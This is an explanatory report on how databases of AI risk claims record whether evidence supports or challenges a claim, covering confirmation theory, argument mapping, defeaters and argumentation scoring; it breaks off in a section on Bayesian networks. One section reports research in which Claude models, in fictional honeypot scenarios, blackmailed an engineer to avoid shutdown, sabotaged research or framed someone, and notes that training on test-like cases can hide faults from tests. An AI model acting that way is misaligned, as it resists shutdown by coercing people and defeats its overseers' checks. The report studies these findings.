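# How databases of AI risk claims record whether evidence supports, challenges or only relates to a claim

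## Claims, evidence and the links between them

A database of AI risk claims is a collection of statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence, together with the studies, test scores and reported accidents that bear on them. Some databases hold only the statements, others hold only the evidence, and a few try to link the two. Linking them is difficult because the person who enters a study beside a statement, usually called the curator, has to record whether the study makes the statement more believable, makes it less believable, or is only about the same subject. The curator is often unsure, and whether readers learn of that doubt depends on which fields the entry form has.

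### The vocabulary

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false and that a database presents for assessment. Some databases call it a finding. An example, about a fictional hiring program, is "Sift rejects women more often than equally qualified men". "Gender bias in hiring software" is a topic rather than a claim, because no evidence could count against it.

An *evidence item* is anything that may bear on the claim, such as a study result, a test score, an incident report or a document. Suppose testers send Sift 1,000 pairs of job applications, identical except for the first name, and Sift rejects the versions with women's names more often. The entry that ties this test to the claim is a *support link*. Despite its name, a support link can also record that evidence counts against the claim. Each link has a *direction*, which is "supports", "challenges" or neither. The test with the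 swapped names supports the claim, while a test that found no difference would challenge it. A newspaper story about a supermarket chain buying Sift does neither, though a keyword search would find it.

*Strength* is how far the evidence should change belief in the claim, given its direction. A test with a thousand pairs of applications should change a reader's belief a good deal, and one disappointed applicant's complaint very little. *Label confidence* is how sure the curator is that the recorded direction is right. People easily confuse it with strength. The complaint is weak evidence, but its direction is clear. The test could be excellent and still leave a curator unsure of its direction if the summary reports more rejections for women but the results table shows the opposite. If a form has a single box marked "confidence", curators may enter either quantity.

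The *target proposition* is the exact statement that someone judged the evidence against. For example, if the testers applied only for warehouse jobs, the curator might have labelled their result "supports" for the claim "Sift rejects women more often for warehouse jobs". If an editor later rewords the claim to cover all jobs, the label will stay the same, even though no one has judged the result against the new wording.

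*Provenance* is the record of who made a statement, when and from what source, such as "R. Patel, 3 March, from page 12 of the testers' report". The link between the report and the claim needs its own provenance, because the testers wrote the report but Patel decided that it supports the claim. Patel could be wrong about that even if the report is correct.

### The kinds of database

An incident list collects events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. MIT publishes one that lets users sort cases by type of risk, severity of harm, number of people affected and alleged developer. Journalists and regulators can search such lists for precedents, and a company about to install a system can find out what went wrong for others.

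The same site has a catalogue of AI risks, whether or not they have happened yet. It holds more than 1,700 risks from 65 frameworks, which are schemes for describing and sorting risks. The site also maps AI laws and policies to the risks they address, and includes a ranking of risks by 272 experts. MIT lists governments, industry and academia among the users, and endorsers quoted on the site mention company risk management and better-grounded policy discussion.

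Incident lists and risk catalogues can both serve their purpose without support links. An incident list mostly contains evidence without claims, and a catalogue is roughly the reverse. However, a catalogue entry often only names a risk, so a curator who wants to attach a study must first decide what the entry claims.

Evaluation trackers record how AI models score on tests, such as tests of hacking skill or willingness to deceive. Developers, government testers and customers use the trackers to compare models and watch for dangerous abilities. Whether a score supports or challenges a claim depends on the claim. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, that supports "this model can find flaws in software" and may challenge "this model is no better than last year's", but it has no obvious bearing on whether anyone will misuse the model.

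A claim wiki states conclusions in prose, usually for readers who want an overview before they do research or fund it. The Longterm Wiki has an entry on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. According to its summary, researchers currently understand less than 5% of the computations in the most advanced models. The key points below the summary mention that researchers extracted more than 34 million interpretable features (internal patterns that a person can make sense of) from one model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The list doesn't state whether this result supports or challenges the summary, so readers have to guess. The number sounds impressive, but to judge it they would need to know how many features there are in all.

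An argument map is a diagram of claims joined by lines that mark reasons and objections, and these links are its main content. The most widely used version is the debating website Kialo, where people post arguments for and against a thesis and rate how much each one affected their view. The ratings show how strong the crowd finds an argument, but not how sure anyone is that its author put it on the correct side.

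### One claim and two sources

AI companies use alignment training to try to make their models behave as intended, for example by being honest and refusing to do harm. No company can train a model on every situation it will meet, so much depends on the claim that "alignment training changes a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on". Two publications from 2026 bear on this claim.

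The experiments come from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They follow up on a finding that models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional dilemmas. The team measured this with three "honeypots", made-up scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. One version of Claude misbehaved 22% of the time.

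The team first trained the model on similar scenarios in which an AI resists the temptation to misbehave. About 10,000 such examples brought the rate down only to 15%. When the examples also had the AI reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger training set. The team then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice but has no tools and takes no action. This training did as well on the honeypots as the best training on similar scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

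The team also ran an automated audit, a broader set of checks for bad behaviour. The advice-trained model scored best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Direct training on honeypot-like cases nearly eliminated the problem on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce misalignment on the audits. They consider this a hazard in itself, because such training can hide a fault from the test that would have revealed it.

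The other publication, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely towards work that can help with safety soon. It also states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

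The claim doesn't specify how much alignment training has this effect. It could mean some of it, most of it or any particular method, and whether the evidence supports or challenges the claim depends on which is meant. A curator with two fields to fill might still enter "supports" for the May experiments and "challenges" for the December statement.

| Wording of the claim | Kutasov and colleagues | Lindsey |
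|---|---|---|
| Some alignment training changes behaviour in unlike situations | Supports, strongly | Neither: "often" leaves room for exceptions |
| Alignment training usually changes behaviour in unlike situations | Unclear: one method carried over and another did not | Challenges |
| Training on cases like a test changes behaviour beyond that test | Challenges | Challenges, less directly |

The middle row is hard to label. The team chose its methods to find one that worked, so the proportion that worked doesn't show what alignment training usually does. Labelling the row "mixed" would wrongly treat the results as evenly balanced.

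Two other words in the claim, "unlike" and "changes", also cause problems. "Unlike" is a matter of degree. Kutasov and colleagues consider the advice conversations substantially different from the honeypots, and in format they are. A sceptic could reply that both concern someone who might reach a goal by breaking the rules, and that a real test of the claim would use situations without that resemblance. Some of the team's other results partly answer this objection. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, mixed with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. "Changes" is weaker than "improves", since a model that behaved worse in new situations would also satisfy the claim.

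Both sources come from one company. The experiments used Anthropic's models, training methods and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may get different results. A database that displays "2 sources" beside the claim would wrongly suggest that they are independent. They also differ in kind, since one reports measurements and the other gives a team's overall judgement. The usual suspicion that a company will flatter its own safety work applies more to the May paper than to the December one. But Lindsey is not a disinterested critic, because the update argues for monitoring models and tracing the causes of bad behaviour, which matter more if training is unreliable. The two sources may not disagree. They are seven months apart, the models had changed in that time, and one method could carry over even if such training often doesn't.

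### Where the drawn link comes from

In 1913, long before databases, John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, published a "Chart Method" for showing how the facts and claims in a trial are linked. Every fact, claim, explanation and denial gets a numbered symbol, and lines between the symbols show which items are meant to prove which others. A separate key briefly describes each numbered item. Dots inside the symbols show whether the person drawing the chart believes that piece of evidence.

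Goodwin (2000), in *Wigmore's Chart*, describes the method as an aid for advocates and finds in it the unusual idea that an argument is as strong as its ability to meet objections. A chart can show this directly because it includes the objections. Lawyers had almost forgotten the method by the 1960s. Textbooks commonly credit the philosopher Monroe Beardsley with inventing the argument diagram, citing *Practical Logic* (1950), but Goodwin points out that Wigmore's method came 37 years earlier.

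An argument diagram can omit its author's doubt about a link, as Beardsley's own worked example shows. He took apart a short passage on art and propaganda, numbered its statements and drew arrows from reasons to conclusions. One statement noted that some people dislike the conclusion, and he left it out because it gave no support. Another pointed to the "academic monstrosities" of official Nazi painters. Beardsley remarked that its logical relation to the previous statement was unclear, but he still drew it as support, with the same kind of arrow as the others. His method also had no separate mark for opposition until 1973, when Stephen Thomas proposed dotted arrows for reasons against a conclusion.

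In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin examined what justifies linking evidence to a claim. His model splits an argument into parts. The *claim* is what someone wants others to accept, and the *grounds* are the facts they offer for it. The *warrant* is the reason those facts bear on that claim. A *qualifier*, such as "probably", limits how firmly the claim follows, and a *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which it would not follow.

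In the alignment example, the grounds are the low misbehaviour rates after advice training. The warrant is that acting alone with tools is a different situation from advising a person in a chat. A suitable qualifier would be "for some methods, in the models tested". A rebuttal might begin "unless the honeypots resemble the advice conversations more than they seem to". The sceptic above accepted every number in the experiment but attacked the warrant. An objection like this, to the link rather than the claim, is now called an undercutter, and "rebuttal" now more often means evidence against the claim itself.

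Leclerc, Verges and Vial (2022) see similarities between Wigmore's and Toulmin's approaches. Both draw an arrow between a claim and its data, and Toulmin's warrants and rebuttals resemble Wigmore's distinction between facts that corroborate an inference and facts that explain it away. *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, a survey by Reed, Walton and Macagno, also traces the technique to both the study of everyday argument and the law of evidence.

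A different approach came from planning, where Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel developed the issue-based information system in the 1970s. It begins with a question, called an issue. People propose answers, called positions, and attach arguments that support or oppose each one. This suits the alignment example rather well. Under the issue "How far does alignment training carry over?", the positions might be "some methods do", "most methods do" and "only methods unlike the test do". A database could link the May experiments to each position separately and give each link its own direction. Nobody would have to choose one label for the whole paper, but somebody would have more links to judge. Programmers turned the scheme into software in the 1980s with gIBIS, which displayed the issues and arguments as a map, and by 2013 there were more than 60 programs for drawing arguments.

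*Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes a map of AI policy proposals, such as regulating interpretability or restricting research collaboration with China, that Harrison worked on for a month or two. The map used one shape of box for claims and others for policy proposals, research questions and real-world variables. These categories were clear enough, but many of the lines between the boxes were, by Harrison's own account, "undefined placeholder relationships". Policy researchers were meant to browse the map instead of starting each literature review from nothing, and Harrison thought it plausible that this could halve the time a review took. The idea was never tested, because a funder turned the project down and work stopped. One reader commented that such tools have "consumed many years of brilliant lives", usually for little result.

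## Theory of a single link: what it means for evidence to support a claim

A database needs to define "supports" because two curators can both use the word correctly and mean different things by it. Philosophers of science call the relation between evidence and claim "confirmation", and a widely used definition is based on probability. An evidence item supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable, given everything else one knows. It challenges the claim if it makes the claim less probable, and does neither if the probability stays the same. In symbols, with *h* for the claim, *e* for the evidence and *k* for the background knowledge, *e* supports *h* when P(*h* | *e*, *k*) is greater than P(*h* | *k*).

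To apply the definition, a curator compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*:

P(*e* | *h*, *k*) / P(*e* | not *h*, *k*)

A ratio above 1 means that the evidence supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 means that it challenges the claim. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability, and it is simplest when written in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

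odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that Sift, the fictional hiring program, rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The odds are 1 to 1. Testers then report that Sift rejected more of the applications with women's names. Such a report is 60% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, since chance or a faulty test could also produce it. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 1 and the probability to 75%.

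By this definition, if a result supports a claim, the absence of that result must challenge the claim, at least slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates this with a father suspected of abusing his child. A psychiatrist might treat the child's accusation as a sign of guilt, but also treat the lack of an accusation as a sign of guilt, on the theory that violence had frightened the child into silence. On the probability account, the accusation and its absence cannot both be evidence of guilt. People who test AI models can be tempted to reason the same way. If misbehaviour in a honeypot supports the claim "this model would do harm if it could", then good behaviour must be evidence against it, though perhaps very weak evidence, even if the model may have spotted the trap. Before entering "supports", a curator can ask which label the opposite result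 would have received.

### Raising a probability and making it high

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses of "confirm". In one, evidence confirms a claim by raising its probability. In the other, which he called firmness, evidence confirms a claim if the claim is probable given that evidence.

Evidence can raise a claim's probability and still leave it low, as with a test for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. A positive result is 18 times as likely in someone with the disease (a likelihood ratio of 18), so it is good evidence of the disease. But it raises the probability only from 0.1% to about 1.8%. In the sense of firmness, the positive result would confirm that the patient doesn't have the disease, because that claim is still about 98% probable.

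A support link needs to mean that the evidence raises the claim's probability, because the link describes what one evidence item contributes. The claim's overall probability depends on all the evidence together, so it belongs in a field on the claim. Under the firmness reading, where evidence supports a claim only if it makes the claim probable, almost no single item would support a general claim. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) points out that observing one thing that fits a generalisation cannot usually make the generalisation probable.

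Instructions for labellers can easily mix the two senses. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check the claims in about 1,500 Wikipedia biographies, scoring each from −1 (refuted) to 1 (supported). The instructions define supporting evidence as whatever gives "greater reason to believe" a claim, all else equal, which is the sense of raising the claim's probability. But they explain a score of 0 as meaning both that the claim is neither supported nor refuted and that it is equally likely to be true or false. In one worked example, the claim is that Ottawa is a city in Ontario where the actor Matthew Perry went to school. The labeller has found no relevant sentences, and the correct score is 0. That score accurately reports the lack of evidence, but a lack of evidence is no reason to think such a specific claim is as likely to be true as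 false. Scores between 0 and 1 are also ambiguous, because they indicate that part of a claim may lack evidence. A 0.5 could mean good evidence for half of the claim or weak evidence for all of it.

### Direction depends on background assumptions

Even an instance of a general claim can be evidence against it. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, gave an example with two possible worlds. The first has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in picks a bird at random, and it is a black crow. This would happen about once in 10,000 picks in the first world and about once in 1,000 in the second. The black crow is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is evidence *against* the claim that all crows are black.

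Hempel (1967), whose work on confirmation Good was criticising, replied that Good had brought in extra information about the two worlds, and that a report of a black crow, taken by itself, undeniably supports the claim. Curators can hardly follow this rule, though it may be right for a theory of pure logic, because a test score or an incident count means very little without knowledge of how people produced it. Suppose one AI company has reported forty incidents and its rival four. If the law requires both to report the same things, the figures support the claim that the first company's systems are less safe. If reporting is voluntary and careful companies look harder for problems, the same figures may challenge it. Two curators could therefore enter opposite labels without misreading the evidence, and nobody will be able to tell why they disagree unless the link records the assumption behind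 each label.

### When the curator is unsure of the direction

Take the Sift report whose summary and results table disagree. Suppose Patel, the curator, is 70% sure that the summary is right and Sift rejected more women. In that case the likelihoods are 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, as before. If the table is right, they swap, and the ratio is 1/3 instead of 3. Weighting the two possibilities gives:

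- if the claim is true, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48
- if the claim is false, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32

The effective likelihood ratio is 0.48/0.32 = 1.5, so a reader who began at 0.5 should move to 0.6 instead of 0.75. Averaging the ratios 3 and 1/3 directly would give 2.2, which is too high. The calculation assumes that Patel's 70% comes from the report alone. If Patel trusts the summary partly because Sift seems likely to be biased, the calculation counts that opinion twice, once in the label and once in the starting probability.

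A ratio of 1.5 could also describe a tiny test with a perfectly clear result. Both cases justify the same belief today, but the tiny test would benefit from a larger follow-up, while Patel's problem might need only an email to the testers.

The loss is worst when Patel is only 50% sure. Both sums then come to 0.4 and the ratio is exactly 1, the same as for the newspaper story about a supermarket chain buying Sift. But if the testers reply to Patel's email, the probability will go to 0.75 or 0.25, whereas further inquiry will never make the supermarket story matter. Users of a database that stores only the effective ratio cannot tell which of its apparently useless links are worth checking. Storing the strength (a factor of 3, in either direction) separately from the label confidence (50%) allows the database to put those links at the top of a list.

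### Subjective logic

Probabilities for claims have the same weakness. A probability of 0.5 may reflect a great deal of conflicting evidence or none at all. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* presents subjective logic, which distinguishes these two cases and builds partly on an older mathematical theory of belief. It replaces the single probability with an "opinion" made of four numbers. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, and the fourth number, the base rate, is how probable the claim was before any evidence. Multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate and adding the belief turns an opinion back into a probability. In an example from Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2016), a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9 give 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.76.

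Where there are observations to count, the opinion follows from the counts. With *r* observations in favour, *s* against and the usual setting for a true-or-false claim, the formulas are:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). One observation on each side gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and 49 on each side give (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). If the base rate is 0.5, the probability is 0.5 in all three cases, but the uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.02.

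Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, call the lack of evidence "vacuity" and the conflict "dissonance". They also describe "vagueness", as when a colour-blind person can rule out black and white but can't tell whether a ball is red or green. Vagueness requires at least three options, so it cannot arise for a claim that is simply true or false. It can arise for a direction, which may be "supports", "challenges" or "neither". Patel at 50% is in much the same position as the colour-blind person, since Patel can rule out "neither" but can't tell whether the report supports or challenges the claim. A database could offer "supports or challenges" as a separate label.

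Engineers have applied subjective logic to links in assurance arguments, which set out step by step why people should trust a system to be safe. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) attach two opinions to every link, one about the conclusion if the evidence holds and one about the conclusion if it doesn't. Together these opinions act as Toulmin's warrant, and whoever enters them can justify them separately from the evidence. In the paper's worked example, complete belief in a test result produces a belief of only 0.95 in the claim directly above it, because the link has an uncertainty of 0.05.

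Herd and colleagues acknowledge that longer arguments need more of these numbers, and that the extra effort of supplying them is the main reason few practitioners use such methods. Most AI risk claims also lack comparable observations to count, so a curator would have to invent *r* and *s* for, say, an expert's overall judgement. A high uncertainty also doesn't indicate what is missing, which might be an experiment nobody has run or a page that Patel hasn't read.

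### Objections to the claim and objections to the link

Doubts can also go into a database as reasons instead of numbers. The philosopher John Pollock studied "defeaters", pieces of information that oblige someone to give up a conclusion even though the original premises still stand. In an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that not all swans are white. This is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, whom they trust, tells them that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting* defeater, because it is a reason to stop inferring from Herbert's statement that not all swans are white. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident, and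 it doesn't cast doubt on whether Herbert made the statement. Pollock's diagrams show the difference by pointing the arrow from a rebutting defeater at a conclusion and the arrow from an undercutting one at an inference.

For Sift, a second large test that found no difference between men and women would be a rebuttal. Suppose instead someone discovers that, in the first test, the testers sent the men's applications in the morning and the women's after the vacancies had closed. Even a fair program might then have rejected more women. This discovery is an undercutter. It changes the background knowledge so that the first test's likelihood ratio falls to about 1, but it doesn't show that Sift is fair. A reader who had moved from 0.5 to 0.75 because of that test should go back to 0.5.

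An undercutter therefore has to refer to the link between the evidence and the claim, but many databases have no link it can refer to. If the label is just a word in the claim's record, a curator has to attach the objection to either the claim or the test. If it is attached to the claim, it will look like evidence that Sift is fair. Attaching it to the test will discredit the test for every purpose, though the test may be good evidence that Sift rejects late applications. Databases can solve this by giving each link its own identifier, as they usually do for claims and evidence items.

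Some objections do belong on the evidence item. If the testers made up their numbers, every link from that test fails. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a notation for safety arguments that treats these objections as a separate kind, called undermining defeaters. The vocabulary varies between sources, however. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), "undercutting" means that the evidence is too weak for the confidence required, which this report calls low strength. Anyone merging objections from several sources will have to check what each source means by the word.

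Philosophers also disagree about how undercutters work. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutter weakens a belief only when the person also has a belief about what the first one rests on, so Simon's remark matters only to someone who thinks they are relying on Herbert. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this. The designers of a database with proper links don't have to settle the dispute, since each link already records what evidence the conclusion rests on.

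How to treat an unresolved objection is less obvious. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out a strict rule under which the affected claim counts as unsupported until someone refutes or upholds the objection. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but in a public database it would let anyone disable a claim's evidence by posting an objection. Displaying the link with the objection beside it seems safer, provided readers can see how serious the objection is and what became of it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes fields for this, including the reason for raising the objection, the assumptions used to interpret the evidence, and the potential impact. It emphasizes recording the reasoning when someone dismisses an objection, because reviewers will want to check it. The database should also keep old objections, because a later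 objection can defeat an earlier one. For example, if Simon turns out to have a grudge against Herbert, Herbert's testimony counts again.

### What "neutral" can hide

A form with only "supports", "challenges" and "neutral" pushes at least five situations into the last box.

| State | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The story about the supermarket chain buying Sift | Only a change in the claim or the background knowledge |
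| Inconclusive | The report whose summary and table disagree | A reply from the testers |
| Mixed | A test in which Sift rejects more women for warehouse jobs and more men for office jobs | Splitting the claim in two |
| Not yet assessed | A report that Patel has filed but not read | Reading it |
| Searched for and not found | Patel looked for tests of Sift on older applicants and found none | A wider search, or a new test |

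Some labelling systems even merge "undecided" with "contradicted". In the trial round with human labellers, Walden and colleagues handled one of these states well by including a separate "I'm Uncertain" box on the form. Labellers could use it when they couldn't work out how the source related to the claim, instead of having to enter a 0.

A blank field is ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* mentions flight databases, which show that there is no flight at a certain time by not listing one. This works because everyone assumes that the list is complete. No collection of AI risk evidence is complete, so readers can't tell whether a blank means that Patel searched and found nothing or never searched.

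A search that finds nothing can also be evidence. Suppose a careful search would turn up a complaint 80% of the time if Sift discriminated against older applicants, and 10% of the time if it didn't. Finding nothing then has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.22, so a reader who gave the claim a probability of 0.5 should lower it to 0.18. A careless search would probably find nothing in either case, so its ratio is close to 1. A reader needs to know where and when Patel looked to judge how careful the search was.

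### Objections to the probability account

**Old evidence.** Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it, and physicists regard the oddity as strong support for the theory. But someone who already knows a fact gives it a probability of 1, and mathematically, a fact with a probability of 1 can't raise the probability of anything. This would be a problem for databases, where most of the evidence is already known when someone writes the claim.

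One reply is that the new information in Einstein's case was that the theory logically implied the orbit. Critics answer that the orbit itself, not this discovery, supported the theory. Another reply, which suits curators better, is to set aside the knowledge that the result occurred and ask how probable it would have been if the claim were true and if it were false, as the Sift calculation does.

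A remaining problem is that someone can write a claim to fit the evidence. If Patel reads the report first and then writes "Sift rejects women more often for warehouse jobs on Tuesdays", the claim will fit perfectly, but the fit won't be very impressive. Using probabilities partly solves this, because such a peculiar claim was improbable to begin with. The wordings compared earlier for the alignment-training claim deserve some of the same suspicion, because they were written after the results. If databases recorded when each claim was worded and when its evidence appeared, readers could see which claims came after their evidence.

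**Unknown priors.** Nothing in the Sift report requires a starting probability of 0.5. Philosophers who use Bayes' rule disagree about how freely people may choose their starting probabilities. Permissive Bayesians accept any that obey the rules of probability, while impermissive ones accept far fewer, possibly only one. A database can avoid the question by publishing the likelihood ratio and letting readers apply it to their own starting probabilities. With a ratio of 3, a reader who starts at 0.1 ends at 0.25, and one who starts at 0.9 ends at about 0.96.

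This reply is good but incomplete. To estimate how probable the evidence is if the claim is false, someone has to weigh the different ways the claim could be false. If Sift is fair, chance or a mistake by the testers could have produced the result, and the two are not equally likely to produce it. Broad claims about AI can be false in many ways. Also, nobody measured the 0.6 and the 0.2. *Assurance 2.0* maintains that even an informal comparison is useful because it makes people consider how well the evidence fits the opposite claim, which counters confirmation bias. But *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. For most AI risk claims, rough bands such as "slightly more likely if true" and "much more likely if true" would probably be more honest than decimals.

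Philosophers have proposed several ways to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim, and these can rank the same evidence differently. Suppose one study raises the probability of claim A from 1% to 10%, and another raises the probability of claim B from 50% to 75%.

| Measure | Claim A | Claim B | Stronger support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (new probability minus old) | 0.09 | 0.25 | B |
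| Probability ratio (new divided by old) | 10 | 1.5 | A |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 3 | A |
| Relative distance (share of the gap to certainty that the evidence closes) | 0.09 | 0.5 | B |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists recent defenders of three measures of support (the difference, the likelihood ratio and the relative distance) and reports some consensus against a fourth, the probability ratio. Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* discusses José Zalabardo's argument that the likelihood ratio meets three reasonable conditions which the difference and the probability ratio, among others, fail. Other philosophers think the measures may capture different and complementary ideas of support.

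The four measures disagree about strength, but they agree on whether an item supports a claim, challenges it or does neither. This makes their disagreement less important for a support link. For recording strength, the likelihood ratio has a practical advantage because the curator doesn't need to decide how probable the claim was beforehand. With the other three, two curators who read a study the same way could enter different strengths because they started with different opinions of the claim.

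## Theory of many links: what goes wrong when support is added up or passed along

Most claims worth recording have more than one piece of evidence, and some of that evidence consists of claims with evidence of their own. The support links then form a network, and researchers have proposed several rules for computing from it how believable each claim is. Each rule makes assumptions about the links, and it can give absurd answers if the curators who entered the links did not share those assumptions.

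### Attack graphs

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) wanted to make precise the old saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best". The paper reduces a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, leaving out their content.

A set of arguments is *admissible* if no member attacks another and every argument that attacks a member is attacked by some member in return. Dung uses the term "grounded extension" for the set of arguments that even a cautious reader should accept. A reader can find it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adding any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already accepted, until there are none left to add.

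Take three arguments about Sift, the fictional hiring program:

- A: a test found more rejections of women, so Sift is biased.
- B: the women's applications arrived after the vacancies had closed, so the test shows nothing.
- C: the server logs show that all the applications arrived on the same morning.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the reader accepts C and rejects B. B was the only attacker of A, so the reader accepts A as well. Without C, the reader would accept B and reject A.

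Sometimes two arguments attack each other. In Dung's example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. The cautious rule accepts neither argument. A bolder rule uses the largest admissible sets, called preferred extensions. There are two here, each containing one of the arguments. A database could use this result to mark a claim as contested.

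The method represents attacks, but not support or degrees of strength. It also accepts every argument that nothing attacks. This may be reasonable in a trial, where the other side has a lawyer looking for objections, but many claims in a database have no objections because nobody has examined them.

### Adding support

In *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013) study what they call bipolar graphs, which have arrows for support as well as attack. Combining the two kinds of arrow produces new attacks. An argument *a* attacks *c* if *a* supports *b* and *b* attacks *c*, or if *a* attacks *b* and *b* supports *c*.

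The second of these rules doesn't always make sense. Suppose an honours degree supports getting a scholarship, and one bad mark rules out honours. By the rule, the bad mark is an attack on getting the scholarship. That is correct if honours are the only route to the scholarship, but wrong if students with low incomes can also get one. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex conclude that "support" has no single meaning, and they compare three:

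- *Deductive* support: anyone who accepts *a* must accept *b*.
- *Necessary* support: nobody can accept *b* without accepting *a*.
- *Evidential* support: *b* can stand only if its support goes back to arguments that need none.

These kinds of support all differ from the relation described in the previous section, where evidence makes a claim more probable. If Patel, the curator, entered the Sift test as deductive support, a later study that cleared Sift of bias would count as an attack on the test, even though the testers did get their result. If Patel entered it as necessary support, discrediting the test would count against the claim that Sift is biased, when it should only return readers to the view they held before the test. Evidential support comes closer, because a claim that loses its evidence is no longer accepted, without being counted as false. But a claim is still either accepted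 or not, so a second good test would add nothing to the first.

### Graded scores

Graded methods give every argument a number from 0 to 1. Each argument starts with a *base score*, which supporting arguments raise towards 1 and attacking arguments lower towards 0. One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, which *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) applies to debates.

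Write *v* for a supporter's score, multiplied by the weight of its link if the links have weights. DF-QuAD then works in two steps:

- support *S* = 1 − the product of (1 − *v*) over all the supporters, and attack *A* = the same for the attackers
- new score = base + (1 − base) × (*S* − *A*) if *S* is at least as large as *A*, and otherwise base − base × (*A* − *S*)

If a claim has a base score of 0.5 and one supporter scoring 0.5, *S* is 0.5 and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With a second supporter of 0.5, *S* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the claim rises to 0.875. Adding an attacker of 0.5 would then lower it to 0.625.

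These numbers depend heavily on the choice of rule, even though they look like probabilities. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) compares DF-QuAD with quadratic energy, a rule that adds up the supporters' scores, subtracts the attackers' and maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Under quadratic energy, the claim reaches only 0.6 with one supporter and 0.75 with two. The two rules differ more in extreme cases. If five supporters and one attacker all have a score of 1, DF-QuAD leaves the claim at 0.5, because *S* and *A* are both 1, while quadratic energy moves it to 0.97. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) lists several more rules and adds a new one.

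The base scores are another weak point. According to *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026), some systems take them from experts or fixed criteria, some take them from users' votes, and others start with arbitrary values. Votes are risky in a database of evidence because, if the voters have already read the Sift test, their votes reflect it and the support link counts it again.

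A curator can use a link's weight to weaken the link, but not to record doubt about whether the evidence supports or challenges the claim. In the first example, a weight of 0.5 on the link would move the claim to 0.625 instead of 0.75. That doesn't help Patel with the inconsistent Sift report, which might support the claim or challenge it. Patel can't enter both links, because the definition doesn't allow the same item to support and attack the same claim, so the report has to go on one side or be left out.

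### Bayesian networks and double counting

A Bayesian network is a graph of probabilities in which each node is something that may be true or false, such as a claim or the existence of a report. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each node has a table of its probability for each combination of true and false among the nodes that point to it. Missing arrows matter too, because they show which nodes do not depend directly on each other.

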